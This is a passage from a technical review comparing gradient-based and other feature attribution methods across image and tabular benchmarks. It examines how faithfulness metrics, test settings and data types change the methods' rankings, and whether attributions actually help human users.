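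The results also varied in ways a user could not have predicted. Guided backpropagation, for instance, was among the better methods for a VGG-19 network on ImageNet but third from last for a VGG-19 on food photographs. Duan and colleagues repeated four of the cases with ROAD, which is meant to make rankings more consistent, and again found no strong correlations.

Meta-Rank and LATEC reach different conclusions partly because LATEC averages each method's rank over up to 11 faithfulness metrics, while Meta-Rank compares the rankings from one removal test at a time. Averaging pulls most methods towards the middle and hides reversals on individual metrics. Rankings from a single test are closer to what a reader of a typical paper sees.

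### Why gradient times input leads Meta-Rank

Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into one score per method. For each pair of methods, they take the share $P$ of cases in which the first beats the second, and look for scores $\kappa$ that satisfy

$$\kappa_1 - \kappa_2 = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Eight methods form 28 pairs, so the scores can fit all the shares only approximately. The results were:

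| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Deconvolution is an older method related to guided backpropagation. If the scores use the natural logarithm, they imply that gradient times input beats the plain gradient in about 91% of cases but beats Integrated Gradients in only about 56%, which is close to chance.

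This is the best result for gradient times input in a large image benchmark, and it agrees with LATEC's main table that gradient times input is more faithful than the plain gradient. It is weaker evidence that gradient times input is the strongest method overall, because all eight methods tested pass a signal backwards through the network. Duan and colleagues did not include occlusion, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad, ordinary Grad-CAM or Expected Gradients. In LATEC, Expected Gradients was ahead of gradient times input on both faithfulness and stability for images. Duan and colleagues also left out transformers.

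The test may also favour gradient times input if the value that replaces removed pixels is zero on the network's input scale. Duan and colleagues instead credit the method's success to attributions that are more stable when the image changes. LATEC's results do not support this explanation, since gradient times input ranked 12th of 17 for stability on images.

### Testing on one's own data

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* also finds that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another. Results varied significantly across its eight image datasets, even for the weight-randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues. Methods that need more computation and have a stronger theoretical basis did not always do better. On some datasets, for example, the SHAP version of DeepLIFT did not beat ordinary DeepLIFT.

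Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how the metrics are implemented. The paper builds on work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that removal scores depend strongly on whether masked pixels are replaced with zeros or random noise, and on which pixels are removed first. The paper stops its deletion test after 15% of the pixels, to avoid creating images too unlike the training data, and measures changes in the logit. Other benchmarks remove more of the image or measure changes in the probability, and either difference could alter a ranking.

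The paper therefore recommends that developers run the metrics on their own dataset and network instead of relying on a published ranking. It also suggests using several methods together, because some do well where others do badly. Duan and colleagues found that the ranking for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs hardly changed between 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data. A developer may therefore be able to compare methods once, late in training, without repeating the comparison for later versions from the same run. They did not compare separate training runs, so a network trained again from scratch may still need a new test.

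## Studies that test the same methods on images and tables

Few studies run the same methods on both images and tables, which would be the most direct test of the claim. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, and Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, both include the plain gradient. It ranks near the bottom on images in both studies. On tables, it does better in *DeepFaith* but stays in the lower half in Murphy and Shrestha's study. Lee and colleagues, who built small networks by hand, also ran gradient times input on both types of data.

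| Study | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | images and tables | not tested | images only |
| Murphy and Shrestha | images and tables | images and tables | not tested |
| Lee and colleagues | not tested | not tested | images and tables |

*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) also covers text, images and tables, but it compares broader families of explanation methods, from local linear approximations to sparse autoencoders.

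### DeepFaith

DeepFaith is a neural network that produces attributions for another model. Guo and colleagues first train it to imitate older methods' explanations, using only the ones that do well on ten faithfulness metrics. They then train it to give scores that correlate with the effect of removing features.

They compared it with the older methods on photographs and retinal scans, using one transformer (DeiT) and two convolutional networks, and scored each image in 196 patches. For the tables, they used small fully connected networks on NAP, a health survey of 2,278 people, and WCD, the yearly spending of 440 wholesale customers. The figures below are average ranks over the ten metrics, and lower is better.

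| Task | Methods | DeepFaith | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, DeiT | 15 | 3.4 | 13.2 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 12.3 |
| Retinal scans, EfficientNet | 15 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| Retinal scans, ResNet | 15 | 4.1 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| ImageNet, DeiT | 15 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
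| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 15 | 4.4 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 15 | 3.3 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| NAP (table) | 9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | – | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| WCD (table) | 9 | 1.8 | 4.9 | – | 5.2 | 8.9 | 2.7 |

On images, the plain gradient ranked between 12th and last of 15 methods. Gradient times input ranked third or fourth on the transformer but 14th or last on the convolutional networks. Hesse and colleagues, however, had found that gradient times input did poorly on their transformer, ranking bird parts in an order almost unrelated to the parts' effects. The good result on photographs is also hard to check, because the detailed scores printed for ImageNet with DeiT are a copy of those for retinal scans with EfficientNet.

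On tables, the gradient tied for second on NAP and came fifth on WCD. The scores behind these rankings are doubtful, so the apparent large improvement over images may not be real.

### Problems with DeepFaith's tabular scores

On NAP, the eight older methods have identical scores to three decimals on four of the ten metrics. Tied methods apparently all receive the better rank, since the nine methods' average ranks have a mean of 3.5, and without ties it would be 5. The gradient's average rank of 2.8 is therefore only slightly better than the mean.

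The gradient and Integrated Gradients also have identical scores on all ten metrics for NAP and on eight of ten for WCD. The other two metrics draw random groups of columns, which can explain the small differences. The two methods could agree if the networks were nearly linear and the software left out the final multiplication in Integrated Gradients. Otherwise, the software may have computed the same scores twice.

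DeepFaith's lead on the tables is doubtful too. One metric measures the average drop in the output as columns are removed, and another measures the average output that remains. Their sum should roughly equal the network's average output for the unaltered rows, so it shouldn't depend much on which method ranks the columns. On NAP, the sum is 0.82 for every older method and 0.99 for DeepFaith. On WCD, it is about 0.57 for the older methods and 0.92 for DeepFaith. On the retinal scans, DeepFaith's sum agrees with the others. The tabular comparison therefore seems to have used different rows, networks or outputs for DeepFaith than for the older methods.

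A probability of 0.57 is also close to chance in a two-class task such as WCD, so the older methods had little behaviour to explain. These two tables are weak evidence that the gradient does better on tabular data than on images.

### Reveal-IG on images

Murphy and Shrestha propose Reveal-IG, a method related to Integrated Gradients. It starts with a broad distribution of possible inputs and gradually narrows it around the actual input, whereas Integrated Gradients moves through single inputs.

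They compared eight methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their main score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. They computed it once with pixels ranked by the size of their attribution, and once with only positive attributions counted. Six of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | ResNet-50: size | ResNet-50: positive only | ViT-B/16: size | ViT-B/16: positive only |
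|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.149 | 0.198 |
| Blur-IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.495 |

Blur-IG is a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred copy of the image. The plain gradient ranked last of the eight methods in every column and placed the smallest share of its positive attribution on the object. SmoothGrad ranked fourth and third when scores were compared by size regardless of sign, but seventh when only positive scores counted.

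The way they combined colour channels may have made the gradient method perform worse. They summed the signed scores of the three channels, so a pixel with gradients of 3, −2 and −1 gets a score of 0, even though the network responds to each colour. Simonyan and colleagues instead kept the largest absolute value, which would give this pixel a score of 3.

### Reveal-IG on tables

The tabular half uses three regression tasks (bike rentals, California house prices and wine quality) and networks with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. Murphy and Shrestha standardised all columns and used three removal tests:

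- Sufficiency keeps the 20% of columns with the largest scores, sets the rest to their averages and measures the change in the prediction. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness sets the top 20% to their averages and keeps the rest. Higher is better.
- Directional insertion reveals columns from the highest signed score to the lowest, then in reverse order, and compares the two prediction curves. A higher score means that columns with positive attributions raise the prediction and those with negative attributions lower it.

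| Table and test | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Expected Gradients | Kernel SHAP | LIME | Ablation | Reveal-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes, directional insertion | 0.098 | 0.131 | 0.819 | 0.636 | 1.010 | 0.082 | 0.881 | 0.973 |
| Bikes, sufficiency | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.514 | 0.486 | 0.378 | 0.570 | 0.401 | 0.367 |
| Bikes, comprehensiveness | 0.675 | 0.643 | 0.641 | 0.706 | 0.848 | 0.543 | 0.801 | 0.817 |
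| Houses, directional insertion | 0.017 | −0.393 | 2.229 | 2.125 | 2.348 | −0.677 | 2.037 | 2.183 |
| Houses, sufficiency | 1.019 | 0.905 | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.448 | 1.488 | 0.705 | 0.525 |
| Houses, comprehensiveness | 1.063 | 1.399 | 1.011 | 1.053 | 1.018 | 1.075 | 1.397 | 1.074 |
| Wine, directional insertion | −0.587 | −0.660 | 1.371 | 1.116 | 1.505 | −0.657 | 1.220 | 1.438 |
| Wine, sufficiency | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.704 | 0.726 | 0.638 | 0.773 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
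| Wine, comprehensiveness | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.894 | 0.852 | 1.008 | 0.672 | 1.137 | 0.928 |

The plain gradient never ranked higher than fifth of the eight methods. SmoothGrad came first once, on comprehensiveness for house prices, but it led ablation by 0.002, with margins of error of about 0.07. On the same table, it came seventh for directional insertion. Kernel SHAP came first in six of the nine rows.

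Directional insertion tests contribution, which explains why the gradient scored near or below zero. Suppose a model is f = 2a + b, and a row has a = −1 and b = 1 after standardisation. Revealing a lowers the prediction by 2, and revealing b raises it by 1, so b should rank first in this test. The gradient, (2, 1), ranks a first, while gradient times input, (−2, 1), ranks b first. Gradient times input would probably have done much better than the gradient in this study, as Integrated Gradients did, but the study does not show whether it would have come close to Kernel SHAP.

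The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests also favour some methods. Murphy and Shrestha point out that Kernel SHAP and ablation work by replacing features, as these tests do.

The gradient was also unstable. They shifted each row by a distance of 0.1 in 50 random directions and recorded the largest change in the attribution, relative to the size of the shift. On house prices, this ratio was 80.6 for the gradient, 38.8 for SmoothGrad and 8.6 for Kernel SHAP. The house-price network therefore seems to be much less linear than those in OpenXAI, even though it is just as shallow.

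### How tuning affects the older methods

Both studies propose a new method and use older ones as baselines. DeepFaith's training uses quantities close to the metrics later used to evaluate it. Murphy and Shrestha tried seven settings of Reveal-IG on the same photographs and used the one that did best overall. Its size-based score on ResNet-50 ranged from 0.104 to 0.196 across these settings, so a poor choice would have put it well behind SmoothGrad's 0.165. Murphy and Shrestha ran most of the competing methods with default settings and adjusted only Blur-IG.

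This makes the new methods' lead less convincing, but it does not explain the gradient's low ranks. The plain gradient has no noise level, baseline or number of samples to tune, so poor settings mostly hurt the other methods. Guo and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP with only ten altered copies of each input, and it came last on WCD. Murphy and Shrestha used 512 samples, and it was usually among the best. The datasets differ, so the number of samples may not be the only reason, but poor settings for Kernel SHAP could have raised the gradient's rank in Guo and colleagues' study.

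Tuning matters less for some methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026), an image study that also proposes a new method, used separate settings for localisation and faithfulness. On a localisation test, SmoothGrad scored 0.789 with noise at 15% of the input range and 0.773 at 10%, while the plain gradient scored 0.556.

### Gradient times input on both types of data

The tabular tests by Lee and colleagues should suit gradient times input, because they define most of the correct attributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. Besides the hand-built networks, they trained ordinary ones with three hidden layers on the same tasks. Most of the scores for the trained networks are mean squared errors, where lower is better:

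| Task | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Columns that cancel others | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
| Interacting columns | 0.124 | 0.084 | 0.074 |
| Meaningful zeros | 0.953 | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Logical AND | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| Logical OR | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Shapley value sampling, which estimates SHAP's scores by adding features in random orders, also beat gradient times input on the remaining two tasks. Some results varied widely between training runs, especially on the meaningful zeros task. The result is clearer on the hand-built network for that task, where gradient times input had an error of 11.899 and both Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.000.

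For images, Lee and colleagues placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and measured the share of the attribution that fell on the object. When object and background were unrelated, gradient times input scored 0.955 on a convolutional network, Integrated Gradients 0.949 and DeepLIFT 0.944. These differences are much smaller than the variation between training runs. On a vision transformer, gradient times input scored 0.708 and Integrated Gradients 0.675. DeepLIFT had the same score and the same variation between runs as gradient times input on the transformer, so the software probably computed the same attribution for both.

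Gradient times input therefore looks competitive on images and weak on tables, but the image test leaves out SHAP, LIME, occlusion and Grad-CAM. Other studies, such as Katakam's study of tables, cover only one type of data. There is very little direct evidence for this half of the claim, and none of it shows that gradient times input is the strongest method on both types.

### Why a ranking may differ between tables and images

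The number of features affects how well the methods that compete with the gradient work. With the seven columns of WCD, 128 runs of the model are enough to compute exact Shapley values relative to a fixed baseline. An image of 196 patches has about 10^59 subsets of patches, so SHAP can only estimate the values roughly. The gradient's speed also matters less on tables. In the measurements by Guo and colleagues, occlusion took 186 milliseconds per photograph on ResNet and the gradient took 9. On NAP, occlusion took 0.56 milliseconds and the gradient took 0.25.

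Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a network can spread its response over many of them. Suppose a network responds to the average brightness of a patch of 256 pixels. Each pixel has a slope of 1/256, or about 0.004. If irregularities in the network add random slopes with a standard deviation of 0.02, a single pixel's score is mostly noise. The sum over the patch is much more informative, at 1 give or take 0.3. Summing absolute values would lose this advantage because the noise could no longer cancel. Table columns can also be correlated, but their order is arbitrary, so blurring their scores makes no sense.

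Because pixel values are correlated, real images vary in only some of the possible directions. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (Bordt, 2023) examines whether gradient-based explanations point along these directions. A gradient that points away from them describes changes, such as a faint speckle, that may never occur in real images. In a table, such a gradient can describe a small change that makes two closely linked columns inconsistent.

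The meaning of zero depends more on preprocessing than on the type of data. Zero is the lowest value in the OpenXAI tables, but in Murphy and Shrestha's tables it is the average, and in their normalised photographs it is close to the average colour. For gradient times input, their tables may therefore be more like their photographs than like the OpenXAI tables.

Image networks are usually much deeper than tabular ones, and depth can make gradients noisier. But the network that gave unstable gradients on the house-price data had only two hidden layers, so gradients can be unreliable in shallow networks too.

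Researchers also tend to test tables and images differently. On tables they may add a little noise to a column, whereas on images they often delete or blur large areas. The gradient predicts the effect of small changes best, so this difference in testing alone could make the gradient look better on tables.

### Data, network and test change together

When a method ranks differently on tables and images, the type of data is seldom the only thing that has changed. The comparisons of the plain gradient that cover these two types differ in several ways at once:

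| Study | Data | Network | Test | Place of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | 8 tables | 2 hidden layers of 100 | mostly small noise on columns | within 0.003 of the best on 7 tables |
| Murphy and Shrestha | 3 tables | 2 hidden layers of 64 | columns set to averages | 5th to 7th of 8 |
| Murphy and Shrestha | photographs | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | pixels blurred or restored | 8th of 8 |
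| Guo and colleagues | 2 tables | small fully connected | ten faithfulness metrics | tied 2nd and 5th of 9 |
| Guo and colleagues | photographs, retinal scans | DeiT, EfficientNet, ResNet | ten faithfulness metrics | 12th to 15th of 15 |

The first two rows both cover small networks on tabular data, yet the gradient ranks near the top in the first and in the lower half in the second. The most obvious difference between them is the test, although the datasets and training also differ. Murphy and Shrestha use different networks and metrics in the two halves of their study, so their results cannot isolate the effect of data type. Guo and colleagues use metrics with the same names throughout, but removing one of seven columns differs from removing a patch of an image.

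The ranking of methods can also change between datasets of the same type. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same metrics and network design, a ResNet-18, on several image datasets. One metric measures how well the attribution scores correlate with the effect of blurring parts of the image. On this metric, the plain gradient came first of six methods on blood cells, with 0.393, but fifth on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with 0.159. Gradient times input came last on both but second on skin lesions, only 0.001 behind the gradient. A difference this large between one table and one image dataset would therefore not show that the type of data caused it.

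A better comparison would use the same fully connected design on tables and on small images, with the same removal test. This design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. If a researcher shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way and rearranges the first layer's weights to match, all predictions stay the same and each pixel keeps its gradient. The network processes a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels as a row with 784 columns. Any remaining difference in the ranking of explanation methods would have to come from properties such as the number of features, their correlations and the function the network has learned. A researcher could then vary these one at a time.

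## What a high rank says about the quality of an explanation

A high rank matters only if the metric behind it measures faithfulness and if faithful attributions help the people who use them, and either assumption could be false.

### Metrics that decide the winner

OpenXAI's definition of truth guaranteed the gradient a perfect score on logistic regressions. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the settings of a deletion test can decide the winner in much the same way. Their example is a linear model with weights $w_i$. If the test replaces removed features with zero, each removal lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, and gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible order. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead, the expected change is $w_i/2$ whatever the feature's value, and they name the gradient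 and SmoothGrad as optimal. (Strictly, positive noise raises the output where the weight is positive, so the noise would have to be subtracted for the gradient's order to give the fastest fall.)

Deep networks show a similar dependence. Picard and colleagues ran more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 and filled the deleted pixels in 11 ways. The deletion ranking changed a great deal depending on the fill. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion mainly gives high scores to methods that quickly make such images resemble the training data, so its steady rankings are weak evidence of faithfulness.

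*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows on handwritten digits that an explanation's rank can depend on how the test replaces removed pixels. When the paper filled them with zeros, the explanations that also used fixed default values scored best. When it used a surrogate model to help fill them in, the explanation built on that surrogate scored best.

Even metrics that share a purpose can put the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for each pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose a loan model adds 0.8 to an applicant's score for a high income or large savings, but only once if the applicant has both, and 0.2 for a clean payment record. For an applicant with all three, one explanation names income and another names the payment record:

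| Explanation | Score if only this feature stays | Score if only this feature goes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Payment record | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Income is the better explanation by sufficiency because it preserves most of the score on its own, but the payment record is better by comprehensiveness because removing income changes nothing while the savings remain. Both results are correct under their own metric. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately represents the model" leaves several choices open, including which altered inputs to compare and what the explanation is taken to mean for them. They argue that whoever picks a metric has to justify those choices by the intended use.

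### EvalAttAI

The clearest published support for the gradient on images comes from Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*. They objected that deletion and insertion create images the network has never learned to handle, so they altered the image with the attribution itself. If $m$ is the attribution map, each step adds a scaled copy of it to the image:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon m, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

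One study considers an explanation method more faithful the further the network's accuracy falls in its test, and uses a map of random noise as the control. It tested six methods on CIFAR-10 and three sets of small medical images, using an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which has probability distributions in place of fixed weights. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did better than the noise; the other four methods were gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

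Their ranks on CIFAR-10 show how much this depends on the test. Each cell gives a method's place among the six on the ordinary, noise-trained and Bayesian networks, in that order:

| Test | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5, 6, 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Insertion | 2, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 4 | 5, 3, 2 |
| EvalAttAI | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 3, 4, 4 |

Elementary calculus predicts the last row. For a small step, the output changes by approximately

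$$f(x+\varepsilon m) - f(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i m_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Among maps of the same length, the one that points along the gradient makes this sum largest. For the model f = 3a + b at a = 0.1 and b = 2, moving a distance of 1 along the gradient (3, 1) changes the output by 3.16. Moving the same distance along the gradient-times-input map (0.3, 2) changes it by only 1.43, even though that map gives each input's exact contribution to the output. The formula also doesn't rescale the maps to the same length, so a method with larger scores moves the image further.

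Before they ran the test, Nielsen and colleagues expected the gradient to be the most faithful method because it works on the trained model without modification. When it ranked near the top, they recommended it as the primary method. But the gradient is bound to score best on the test's metric when the steps are small, so a high rank cannot show whether it is the best explanation.

The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because adding the gradient of a class's score to an image should raise that score, not lower it. Accuracy would fall if the maps were gradients of the training loss, and the test would then resemble a standard adversarial attack. The paper describes the maps as gradients of the class score but also as derived from the loss.

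The experiment provides some information because the mathematical guarantee covers only very small steps, while the gradient and SmoothGrad kept pointing in a damaging direction over longer distances on four datasets and three networks. Beating random noise is easy, however, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a random direction in a space that large is almost perpendicular to the gradient. A damaging direction also doesn't identify the evidence behind a prediction. For example, a faint speckle over the sky may be enough to change the label of a bird photograph even if the network recognised the bird by its beak.

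### Optimising the deletion score

A deletion score depends only on the order in which an attribution ranks the features. In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) therefore searched for the best order without computing an attribution first. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so they used simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two features and tends to keep swaps that improve the score. On images cut into 16 patches, the score they reached was almost indistinguishable from a theoretical bound on the best possible score.

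They then compared their orders with eight attribution methods on ImageNet photographs cut into 49 patches. The score sums the class probability as patches are removed from least to most important, then subtracts the same sum for the opposite order. For a ResNet-18 with removed patches set to zero, the searched order scored 31.69, Grad-CAM 16.24, the gradient 11.52, Integrated Gradients 10.28 and gradient times input 8.21. Across six networks and three ways of filling the patches, gradient times input came last of the eight methods in all 18 comparisons. It had ranked first in the comparison by Duan and colleagues, which also used removal tests.

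Wang and Wang optimised the order of patch removal solely to make the output fall as fast as possible. With small patches, the heatmaps looked like noise. The probability also dropped quickly when they removed the patches ranked least important first, so those patches mattered too. The search had found places where damage disrupts the network's output, which need not be the places that contain the evidence. An attribution method could earn a good deletion score by highlighting such places.

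Wang and Wang call the best-scoring removal order the metric's "principled explanation" and regard it as faithful to the effect of deleting features. They recommend large patches and a score that combines both orders of removal, which reduces any gap between optimising the score and explaining the model, but they leave open whether the optimum is the explanation people want. Cai and colleagues go further, concluding that such sequences depart from the purpose of an explanation, which is to reflect the model's behaviour. Their conclusion seems right for the noisy orders. It is less convincing for the combined score, where the order found by search is a good answer to a narrow question about deleting patches.

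### The cost and random error of Infidelity

With scores $s_i$ and a random alteration $h$, the Infidelity metric from the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i - \big(f(x)-f(x-h)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

and lower is better. If $h$ is small noise, the metric tests sensitivity, and for a linear model the gradient scores a perfect 0.

Software estimates this average from a limited number of random alterations. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, measured the error in this estimate on photographs of skin lesions by repeatedly drawing between 20 and 640 alterations and comparing the scores. The error ranges of different methods overlapped heavily, so distinguishing the methods took hundreds of model runs per image. Their procedure probably understates the error, because the larger draws shared many alterations. Small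 gaps in published Infidelity scores may therefore be due to chance alone.

An ordinary removal test needs less computation. Iselborn and colleagues found that one such test, Prediction Change, rated the gradient little better than random scores even on linear models, where the gradient measures sensitivity exactly. The problem is how the test treats direction. For the earlier loan applicant with a below-average income and a positive gradient, replacing the income with the average raises the output, as the gradient predicts. But the test rewards high scores for features whose removal lowers the output, so the gradient gets a worse rating.

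Their metric, Directed Prediction Change, accounts for the signs of both the attribution and the alteration, so a method gets credit when the output moves in the direction the method predicted. It involves no random sampling. With 40 model runs per image instead of 640, the median evaluation time fell from 5,714 to 577 seconds.

The experiments applied both metrics to credit records (the HELOC table) and images of skin lesions, using a linear model and a neural network for each and 4,744 combinations of methods and settings. Prediction Change ranked methods that measure contribution first, while Directed Prediction Change, the new metric, ranked the gradient first on the linear models. The methods' scores overlapped much more on the neural networks. The experiments did not include gradient times input. Directed Prediction Change worked less well on images, where each step alters many pixels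 whose effects may conflict.

The correction changes only the direction, so a column far from its average still produces a larger change than an equally steep column close to its average, and the size of each change still reflects contribution. Iselborn and colleagues validate their metric partly by its agreement with Infidelity, which was moderate to strong across methods. When they varied only the settings of LIME on the credit network, the two metrics disagreed, with a correlation of 0.70 where they expected a negative one. They put this down to weaknesses of Infidelity. That may be correct, but comparing the two metrics cannot validate the new one if disagreement is blamed on Infidelity.

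### Evaluating the metrics themselves

Even if nobody knows the correct attribution, a metric can be tested on explanations whose relative quality is known. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool for this called MetaQuantus, which makes minor and disruptive changes to the input or the model. A minor change should leave a metric's scores and rankings nearly the same, while a disruptive one should clearly alter them. A metric that fails either check is unreliable, but one that passes both could still measure the wrong thing. For example, a metric that measures only how smooth a heatmap looks might pass both.

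Another approach is to measure a metric's diagnosticity, the share of cases in which it rates a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Chan and colleagues proposed this for attributions, with random scores as the unfaithful explanations. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends it to language models' written explanations, and edits the models so that the researchers know which explanation is faithful. The approach is weak for comparing attribution methods because telling an attribution from random scores is easier than choosing between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. F-Fidelity's check has the same weakness.

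Tomsett and colleagues tested whether metrics agree with one another, as the questions in a good psychological test do. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they found that the method ranked highest on one metric was often ranked lowest on another. The disagreements in LATEC fit this pattern. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications relevant to automatic evaluation and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, but found no consensus on which to use.

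### Sensitivity to settings

Some methods also have settings of their own, and a rank applies only to the settings that the researchers used. SmoothGrad's noise level determines how large a region the attribution describes. Take the function with fine ripples from the section on theory, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, at $x=0$. With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad gives

$$1 + 10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$$

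The SmoothGrad score is 10.95 at a noise level of 0.0001, 7.07 at 0.001 and 1.11 at 0.003. Each value is a correct average over the region its noise level covers, so there is no single "SmoothGrad attribution" for a benchmark to rank.

Real networks show this sensitivity too. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested seven methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and found that SmoothGrad's maps changed considerably with both the noise level and the number of noisy copies. It also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial changes. For one photograph, smoothing the ordinary network's map with 800 noisy copies raised its similarity to the other network's plain gradient from 0.52 to 0.74. The paper warns that smoothing can hide a difference between two models. However, the two networks may behave alike over larger changes, in which case their smoothed maps should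 be similar.

The competing methods are no more stable. LIME's maps changed with the random seed, which should not matter. Changing the width of occlusion's square by one pixel changed the localisation score of a typical photograph by about 10% on ordinary networks. Averaging over a dataset hides most of this variation, because gains on some images cancel losses on others. A method can therefore have a stable average on a benchmark even though its explanation of any particular image depends on an arbitrary choice.

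The plain gradient and gradient times input have no such settings, which makes their results easier to reproduce. Analysts still have to decide whether to keep the signs, how to combine the colour channels and whether to differentiate a logit or a probability.

### Whether attributions help people

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) is the most direct test of whether explanations that score well on metrics are also useful to people. Its 1,150 participants studied images with a network's predictions and attribution maps, then predicted the network's output for new images. The attribution methods included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM. Control groups received no useful explanation.

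The task came in three versions. In the first, the network used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. In the second, it classified leaves, which most people lack the expertise to do. In the third, it confused similar ImageNet classes. Attribution maps helped participants in the first two versions, to a degree that varied by method, but no method helped in the third. The methods' faithfulness scores poorly predicted how much they helped. So even if the gradient had ranked first for faithfulness every time, people would not necessarily learn the most from it.

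Finding a model's faults is harder. In a 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 54 participants saw maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients and judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. They relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were right and largely failed to spot defective models from the maps.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution methods reveal a network's reliance on false cues. They added an artificial signal, such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background, to X-rays and dog photographs, then trained networks on these images so that they knew the networks relied on the signal. The methods, which included the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, were ineffective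 when the user did not know in advance which cue to look for, particularly for the blur, which has no location that a heatmap could mark. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a false cue in networks that did not use it.

The best-known study on tabular data, *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021), had three professional fraud analysts review real transactions, first with the data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter as well. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. They were more accurate with explanations than with only the data and the score. TreeInterpreter works only on tree models, where ordinary gradients are of no use, so the study could not compare gradients with these methods.

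The benefit over the score alone may not be real either. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more realistic design and found no evidence that the explanations added anything. Few studies have tested whether gradient attributions help people who work with tabular data.

### Training networks to produce better maps

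An attribution can also improve without the model improving. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied explanation-guided learning, which trains a network both to classify images and to produce attributions that match human annotations. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a false cue that often appeared with the correct label: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. They then tested the networks on images in which the cue was random.
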